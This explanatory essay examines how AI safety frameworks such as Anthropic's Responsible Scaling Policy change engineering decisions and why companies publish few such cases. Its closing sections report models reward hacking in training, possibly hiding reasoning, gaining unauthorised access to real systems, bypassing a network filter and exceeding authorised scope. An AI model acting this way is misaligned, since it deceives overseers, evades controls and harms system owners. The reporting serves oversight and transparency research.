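# Showing how an AI safety framework shapes engineering work without exposing sensitive information

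## What a safety framework is and what outsiders can see of its effects

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models. Typical risks are models that help someone build a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that proposed the idea in 2023. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

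Anyone can read these policies, but much less is public about what they have changed, such as which launches a company held back or which protections a team built because of them.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start from thresholds. A threshold describes something a model could do, or help someone do, that would call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, has four:

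- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- A model can stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.
- AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later.
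- AI systems can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research itself.

Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one year. For example, if a baseline year tripled both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and with the fastest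 sustained progress it has seen when AI contributed little.

The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared in December 2025 uses two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical one opens a route with no ready precedent. The level affects engineers' work because OpenAI requires safeguards against a High capability before it deploys a model, and against a Critical one while it is still building the model. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels each describe the minimum a model must be able to do to open a given path to severe harm. They cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

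Tests, called evaluations, show how close a model is to a threshold. In an uplift trial, for example, novices work on a task with a model's help and assessors measure how much it helped. Test scores alone rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its Board to pre-approve them. It now asks for an argument that draws on all the evidence. Such arguments involve judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that ruling out an earlier version of the automated-research threshold for its model Claude Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

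A safeguard is a technical or organisational protection. One example is a classifier, a model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Another is a rule that nobody gets access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, without a colleague's approval. Anthropic groups its current safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the third level, for models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons.

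A safety framework also specifies who makes decisions. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. They report it to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the Board and the Trust must also approve the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds.

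Two kinds of public document report the results. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests and protections. A risk report comes out periodically (every three to six months at Anthropic) and explains the risks of the company's models, its protections and its reasons for going ahead. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also has a section on how Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version.

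### From the first policy to the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out levels of AI capability and the protections each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the policy centred on a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own. GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to these frameworks.

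With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic loosened the requirements for tests and safeguards and also listed where it had missed its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing better. This explanation gives outsiders some evidence of how a rule affected engineering work, although in this case Anthropic responded by changing the rule.

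Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed the commitment in that form. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

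Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if all the relevant competitors can show strong safety measures, it will match them or wait. It says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

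The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the change a dramatic shift. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with announcing the change openly but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of those revisions reworded the automated-research threshold, which the company said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

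### Four things a company can publish

A company can publish its policy, its test results, the decision it took, and an account of how it reached that decision and what the decision changed. Process disclosure means publishing that account. A reader would need the account to follow a case, because it covers what a team had planned, which rule applied, who raised it, what the engineers did instead, and what the company gave up by changing the plan.

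Anthropic has made public its definition of the automated-research threshold and a good part of the evidence on whether its models have crossed it. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Some of the forecasts behind Anthropic's view remained redacted.

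On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found nothing about the consequences except that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. The policy lists plans for this threshold, including comprehensive logs of critical AI development work and ambitious security research. But Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, so outsiders cannot tell from the list what the November determination added.

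Large changes to engineering work came soon afterwards. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, and announced several steps. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* lists a pause in general releases of new advanced models, a six-week delay to the early training of the next one, and a 14-day wait before newly trained AI may help research its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were to follow.

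Readers can learn about the rule, the decision and the delay from this coverage, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic would have done the same without a framework. Scripps News reports Amodei's explanation that the training delay was a proactive step, not a response to a security or safety risk, and does not connect the delay to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Diario TI reports that he presented the measures as experiments, without a permanent commitment.

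Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that the 2026 policy requires, comes closer to showing how the framework leads to engineering work. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. The company set the goal in February 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success. It reported on October 19 that it had completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September. A reader can link a requirement in the framework to a goal, and the goal to something engineers built. It is harder to infer from a finished goal whether they would have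 built it anyway, or what they put aside to do so.

### Who wants the path, and what it could cost

Employees have the most direct use for evidence of a framework's effects. Anthropic invites staff to report breaches of its policy, and someone who has never seen how a rule worked in an actual case will struggle to recognise a breach. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and other regular-clearance staff receive a lightly redacted version. Job candidates also look for this evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. Customers also have a practical interest in knowing when a rule might delay or restrict a model they build on.

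A regulator enforcing SB 53 has to judge whether a developer complied with its framework, and the framework's text cannot show this. Researchers want cases to learn which rules change behaviour and which produce paperwork. Rival developers can copy what works, which Anthropic gave in 2024 as a reason for sharing its experience. Anthropic can also use such information about its competitors, because its current policy promises a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is markedly better than its own and that it could adopt at comparable or lower cost. It can hardly compare the costs without knowing what the protection cost the competitor.

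The case for disclosure is strongest where the company has most discretion. Anthropic chooses the tests, interprets them, decides whether a threshold has been met and can rewrite the threshold. In his second post on the 2026 policy, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the arrangement rests on trust, since he saw little in it likely to bind the company in any important way. Anthropic holds that public goals force work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities, and Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes happens but says that at other times it does not. General statements cannot settle the disagreement, because an outsider who sees only a policy, a set of scores and a decision to launch cannot tell a company whose framework regularly forces redesigns from one whose framework has never changed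 anything.

However, candid examples can also help attackers and competitors. An honest account of why a team postponed a launch would naturally describe the weakness it found, perhaps including the kind of request that got past a classifier and how much of the problem remained after the repair. An attacker could start from those details. For this reason, when Anthropic described its planned security controls in 2024, it did so only at a high level. Zinner also quotes Anthropic's explanation that it redacted parts of METR's wider assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, because a competitor who learns that a training method alarmed the safety staff has probably also learned that the method works.

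Disclosure can also help litigants. If a company publishes an objection that its executives overruled and the model later causes harm, the claimant's lawyers have a document they might otherwise have spent years trying to obtain. A company that published nothing would be better placed. Anthropic's exposure grew when it listed its shares in November 2026, because investors can now challenge its safety statements if they lose money. Publishing its 2024 list of missed requirements was comparatively safe, since the company judged that every item posed minimal risk. Outsiders would learn far more about whether the policy constrains the company from a case in which the framework stopped something dangerous, or failed to, but publishing such a case would also give attackers, rivals and claimants far more useful information.

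## Why companies publish few examples of a framework changing a decision

AI companies publish little about their internal decisions, and they have become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT) on how much they disclose. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

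### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

The index has 100 yes-or-no items. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and what the developer does afterwards. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, from public documents. Two people scored each item separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest the results.

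IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. (The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the higher figures produce the reported average.)

The fall since 2024 overstates how much companies changed, because the team rewrote the test. Only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. Individual cases are better evidence. OpenAI's document on GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and when they suspended users, but Wan and colleagues found much less on enforcement in the equivalent document for the later o3. Companies also cooperated less, with the share that agreed to submit reports falling from 74% to 30%, according to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model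 Transparency Index* (2025).

A few items come close to describing internal process. Seven of the 13 developers disclosed risk thresholds, and three disclosed an organisation chart. Three more items cover oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments. Anthropic earned all three points in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the item-by-item score sheet. It earned the oversight point by describing the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but a company that disclosed having no oversight body would also have earned it.

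The index is a reasonable way to score openness, but none of its items covers whether an oversight body or a threshold ever altered a release. A company could score 100 without publishing a single example. The index is therefore evidence of general reticence, and it does not measure the shortage of examples. One item, on how a developer divides computing power among its teams, could at least have indicated how much goes to safety work, but Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

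### When silence should count as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to disclose more than they do. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), each argued that sceptical buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality, which pushes sellers to disclose.

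Suppose, for example, that each company's safety process has a quality score from 0 to 100, and that every score is equally common. Each company knows its score, can prove it without losing anything, cannot fake it, and benefits when outsiders think well of the company.

1. If every company stays silent, outsiders assume the average, 50. A company with a score of 80 gains 30 points of esteem by publishing, and every company above 50 has some reason to do the same.
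2. Outsiders now know that a silent company scores below 50, so they assume 25. Companies between 25 and 50 publish.
3. The assumed score drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

Economists call this unravelling. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that it stops early if disclosure has a cost. Suppose publishing costs a company the equivalent of 20 points, and the lowest published score is *t*. Outsiders assume that a silent company scores *t*/2, the average of everything below *t*. A company at *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − 20 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40. Companies below 40 stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell a 39 from a 2. If the cost rises to 50, *t* reaches 100 and nobody publishes.

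Ronald Dye found a second obstacle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Even when disclosure is free, some companies will stay silent if outsiders are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one company in four has no evidence of its own quality and cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders cannot distinguish these companies, which average 50, from companies hiding low scores. The lowest published score settles at 33.3. The companies hiding scores below that average 16.7 and are as numerous as the companies without evidence, so the silent companies average 33.3 overall. Outsiders assume that score for any silent company, so only companies with higher scores gain by publishing.

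| Assumption | Lowest score a company publishes | Score outsiders assume if a company is silent | Share of all companies that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, everyone has evidence | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Disclosure costs 20 points | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| One company in four has no evidence | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% |
| Both | 56.3 | 36.3 | 33% |

With both obstacles, two-thirds of companies say nothing, and some of them are better than average.

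AI companies face both obstacles, and they differ from the model in ways that make silence even more likely. In Verrecchia's example, disclosure costs every company the same amount. For safety decisions, the harm from disclosure probably rises with the value of the evidence, because the most telling cases are also the riskiest to publish. A company with an excellent process may therefore have the strongest reason to keep its best case private, and outsiders who assume the worst from its silence would be wrong.

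In the model, companies also cannot fake what they disclose. But a real company chooses which examples of its own restraint to publish and how to describe them, and outsiders can rarely check what the engineers had planned before they applied the rule. If readers discount such accounts, a truthful company gains less by publishing one.

Unravelling also needs an audience that notices silence and acts on it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A company's silence about its decisions hardly stands out if all its main rivals are silent too. Disclosure is more common where customers press for it. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues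 explain that businesses building on a model take on some of its risks and want assurances. The groups are small, though, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses.

Companies are also more willing to publish information that helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do, while only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

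### Reasons an outsider could accept

Companies most often cite competition. Anthropic gave the same explanation for declining 27 of the 100 items, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". This covered the size of its training data and the water it used in training, though the benefit to a rival is harder to see for water. Google was more specific, saying that a figure for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could let competitors work out its approach.

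Google's argument also applies to accounts of decisions. To explain why a team delayed a model, a company may have to reveal that the model existed and when its training began. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for models that companies use in their own research in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They accept that details of a model's family could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. They also warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, rivals might speed up their own automation of AI research. A neutral observer has reason to care about this second risk because it affects everyone, not only the company's shareholders.

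The competitive reason has limits. IBM earned every point for the inputs to its model and published an estimated cost of $10 million. At that cost, IBM is an imperfect comparison, because a rival has much more to learn from a company at the frontier. Anthropic is a better example. As Charnock and colleagues note, it disclosed that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, and it published detailed test results before releasing the model. Rivals could learn a good deal from both. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries or delay publication briefly, and give the sensitive version to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. If those measures work, competition justifies withholding a method or a schedule for a while, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a rule changed a plan. Security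 can justify withholding more, depending on the detail.

Contracts are another reason an outsider could accept, because the information may belong partly to someone else. A delayed launch can involve a customer's plans, a cloud supplier's capacity or an evaluator's unpublished findings. The index provides a rough check on how often contracts prevent disclosure, because its scorers generally award a point to a company that says a contract forbids disclosure and explains the obligation. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no point on what it pays for licensed data, because Anthropic cited competitive advantage and did not claim that a contract forbade an answer. Anthropic responded to a question about who owns the hardware it trains on by naming its partnerships with Google and Amazon and calling further detail confidential. Suppliers may well have insisted on this confidentiality. But a company negotiates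 its contracts and can ask a partner for permission to publish, so this reason is persuasive only if the company names the kind of restriction and says that it asked.

Publishing examples also takes a modest amount of staff time. The index team gave companies four weeks to answer 100 items and up to two more on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy. Yet when companies commented on their draft scores, the average rose by 9.71 points, a large gain for a few rounds of correspondence. An account of a decision takes more care than a questionnaire, because engineers, lawyers and security staff all have to read it. But Anthropic already prepares its risk reports in several versions, so one more case would add only part of that work. A shortage of staff time is a good reason to publish two cases a year instead of twenty, but not to publish none.

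### Reasons that mainly protect the company

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report less about risks than about capabilities partly because disclosing risks could increase their liability and lead customers harmed by those risks to sue. This is their interpretation, and no company mentions lawsuits in the justifications they quote. But a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to say so to a transparency project.

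American securities law strengthens the incentive to say nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud rule, but a company can be liable if what it leaves out makes its statements misleading. Suppose a company publishes a case in which its framework stopped a launch and leaves out two in which executives overruled the safety staff. Investors could argue that the published case misled them, which they could not do if the company had published no cases. The law is stricter about the documents a company uses to offer shares to the public, where leaving out a required fact can itself create liability. Anthropic therefore had less freedom to stay silent in its prospectus than it has in a blog post.

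A neutral observer would give little weight to the risk of lawsuits as a reason for not publishing examples if the company only wants to keep evidence from people it may have harmed. The reason is more persuasive if lawsuits over published accounts lead companies to stop writing candid accounts even for internal use, because the staff who have to prevent the next failure would then lose that information too.

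The reputational reason also has two parts. An accurate account of a lapse can embarrass a company, and so can a misreading of that account. Outsiders generally benefit from learning about the lapse, but nobody benefits from the misreading. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators or other outside readers will find a company's practices troubling. They reply that identifying such practices is in the company's own interest, because it can fix them before an incident. That is a good argument for reviewing practices internally, but a company could do so without publishing anything.

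In 2024, after Anthropic announced that staff could anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a reader on an online forum asked why the company did not publish the procedure. The reader could think of no harm except that Anthropic would look bad if the details were weak. Someone replying for the company asked which details would help. They said that people would learn little from the written procedure about whether staff really treated reporting as an option, that preparing internal documents for release took time, and that somebody might seize on a misreading.

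The reader largely withdrew the suggestion that secrecy implied a bad policy. The reader now thought that companies get too little credit for publishing good policies and that hostile readings could do them some harm. Another participant doubted that the harm would be serious, since at worst a few critics would attack a fairly good procedure and call for government oversight. The first reader also proposed, as a compromise, that an outside auditor read the private document and publish an opinion on it.

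The first reader began with Grossman and Milgrom's inference that a company withholds information because it is unfavourable, but dropped it for Verrecchia's reason, that disclosure has a cost. Anthropic's reply correctly noted that a company can publish an excellent procedure that nobody uses, but this is a reason to publish cases. A short account, without names, of a staff report that the company acted on would be better evidence than the procedure itself.

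More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies with private whistleblowing policies why they kept them private. Anthropic gave no reason, but referred the institute to its transparency page and said that it expected to share more soon. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for companies to publish these policies, argues that they contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries publish theirs. Anthropic had already published the outline of its policy in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which provided for anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation and a route to the Board for complaints about the officer. The remaining details might expose weaknesses in the procedure, but they would probably not help a competitor build a model.

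### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Some companies may publish no examples because they have none on file. This is Dye's obstacle, and it is hard to assess because outsiders cannot tell a missing record from a hidden one. When the index team asked Anthropic for an organisation chart, the company answered that it could not provide one reliably because of hiring and role changes, and that publishing one could put some employees at risk. The first reason is about whether Anthropic can keep a chart current and the second is about whether it should release one, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

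Companies can lose track of their decisions more easily than their organisation charts. In the policy text that Stanford CRFM quotes, Anthropic promised to document corrective action when it substantiates a report of a breach. Those records cover failures. When a rule works as intended, an engineer may drop a risky design in an early meeting, before anyone has written a plan, so there is no breach to document. A year later, the team may remember only the design it built. A company is therefore least likely to be able to prove the framework's most routine successes.

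The index partly addresses this kind of doubt. For some items, a developer earns the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who holds it, which distinguishes companies that cannot answer from those that choose not to. A company could similarly state which of its decisions it records and when it began doing so. An outsider could then accept the lack of a record for past decisions, but would have much less reason to accept it for later ones, because the company chooses whether to keep a record.

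## Recording the engineering decisions that a framework changed

The most detailed public account of how a safety framework changed a company's engineering is Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the company's own. He led the writing of version 3.0 and published his post the day Anthropic released it, stressing that the views were his own. He thinks the earlier policy led Anthropic to do work it would not otherwise have done, but he also describes harm it caused.

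### What one insider says the policy changed

Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. He believes the company made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without something very like the policy. Researchers gave priority to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he attributes much of the effect to coordination, because the company needed more than a working classifier. It also had to:

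- build the classifiers into the systems that serve its models to customers
- keep those systems smooth and cheap to run with classifiers strong enough to work
- update the systems as the classifiers changed
- respond to customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked
- decide which customers could have an exemption
- make sure that partners offering its models on other platforms ran the same classifiers and followed the same basic rules

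This work fell to departments with different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, only some people would have prioritised it, and the defence would have been weak because it depended on all of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that could affect the goal and met regularly with the departments. Karnofsky reported to that officer and advised teams on what the commitments required of them.

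His explanation is plausible because several of these tasks cost money or annoy customers, so a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to do them. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. The first person to comment on his post doubted that the work was much of a success and estimated that basically any model can be jailbroken in about ten hours, which would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. The commenter had spent only about five hours on the question and allowed for progress that outsiders could not see. If the estimate is right, the work may have achieved less, but Anthropic could still have done it because of the policy.

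Anthropic later found a large gap in this defence. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company could find the traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. A model that Anthropic used to search them flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the protections, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. An insider's account of a real effort can be accurate and still omit failures that the insider does not know about.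 The gap was still open when Karnofsky published his post, which does not mention it, and Anthropic's risk report that month did not cover the platforms.

The policy also affected Anthropic's security work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, the company focused on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. These limits slow theft because model weights are very large files. Copying a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second but nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second, and the slower rate gives security staff time to notice. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to expand its security capacity more aggressively, which he considers good. He has mixed feelings about the extra attention to protecting weights and limiting outgoing data, though he calls the limits a pretty good bet. Anthropic had also said in 2024, long before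 the argument over version 3.0, that the policy's security targets helped its security team set priorities.

Karnofsky noticed another effect after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The company wrote a report for its Board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard, and gathering the information in one place helped staff see the biggest remaining weaknesses. Since then, when staff discuss exemptions or changes to the classifiers, someone often points out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". Karnofsky likes this pressure because it discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't forbid them. This is direct, if anecdotal, evidence that publishing reasons can affect later decisions before outsiders react.

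### The harms he describes

Karnofsky also thinks the policy distorted priorities. While Anthropic concentrated on weights and outgoing data, he worries that it underinvested in many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it required that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met this weaker requirement without the limits on outgoing data.

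Anthropic wrote the narrower reading into version 2.2 on May 14, 2025, by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. It activated the ASL-3 protections the same month. A fair account would have to mention both the engineering and the amendment.

Karnofsky also worried that the old commitment to pause put pressure on risk assessments. He saw no plausible way to build the protections required at the next thresholds in time, including security against state-backed attackers, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but it reduced its reliance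 on that call by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Staff could achieve strong protection against jailbreaks, so the goal gave their work urgency. The goals for the next level seemed so far out of reach that he saw no choice but to bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or to improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

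This account comes from one insider. Karnofsky helped to invent these policies, which gives him a reason to think they achieved something. He was also defending a version without the old commitment to pause, which gives him a reason to think that commitment did harm. He is more credible because he lists disappointing results too. On its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) agrees that the policy helped it coordinate work on the ASL-3 protections, but it adds no detail and is hardly an independent source. Karnofsky's account is the fullest one available to the public, but it describes a pattern of decisions without documenting any particular one. Neither source identifies an exemption that staff refused or a launch that they moved, or says how many engineers the work took.

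### Other cases

Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance is more specific, though it covers minor matters. The company had run evaluations late, left some techniques out of its tests, replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, and used tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic reported changing its testing practice in response to only one of these four lapses, the missing techniques, by starting to track such gaps systematically. It dealt with the other three mainly by changing or clarifying the policy.

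Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records more trade-offs in the company's roadmap. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase of a prototype for an extremely secure research environment from May 15 to September 30 to free resources for broader security improvements. In October, it judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project, but acknowledged that it had put other work ahead of the physical security controls.

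Anthropic also retired a goal on keeping Claude's training consistent with its constitution, the company's public description of how Claude should behave. It tried a new check on samples of training data but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. For the automated jailbreak search, Anthropic gave a result that outsiders can interpret: the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic writes and grades these goals itself, but it keeps their original wording public so that readers can check the grades against it.

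Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the largest changes. In February, staff saw that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, it wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

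By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could train the model to leave its actual reasoning out of what it writes. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and put those tasks back only after repairing them.

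In early April, Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Because Anthropic disclosed the reassignment at the end of August, readers could easily mistake it for a response to the summer's incidents.

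On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests, after internet access was mistakenly left open in an outside evaluator's environment. In response, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It used the time to build real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests for it, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

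OpenAI changed its plans several times in the same period. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August, it said that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

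A broader pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

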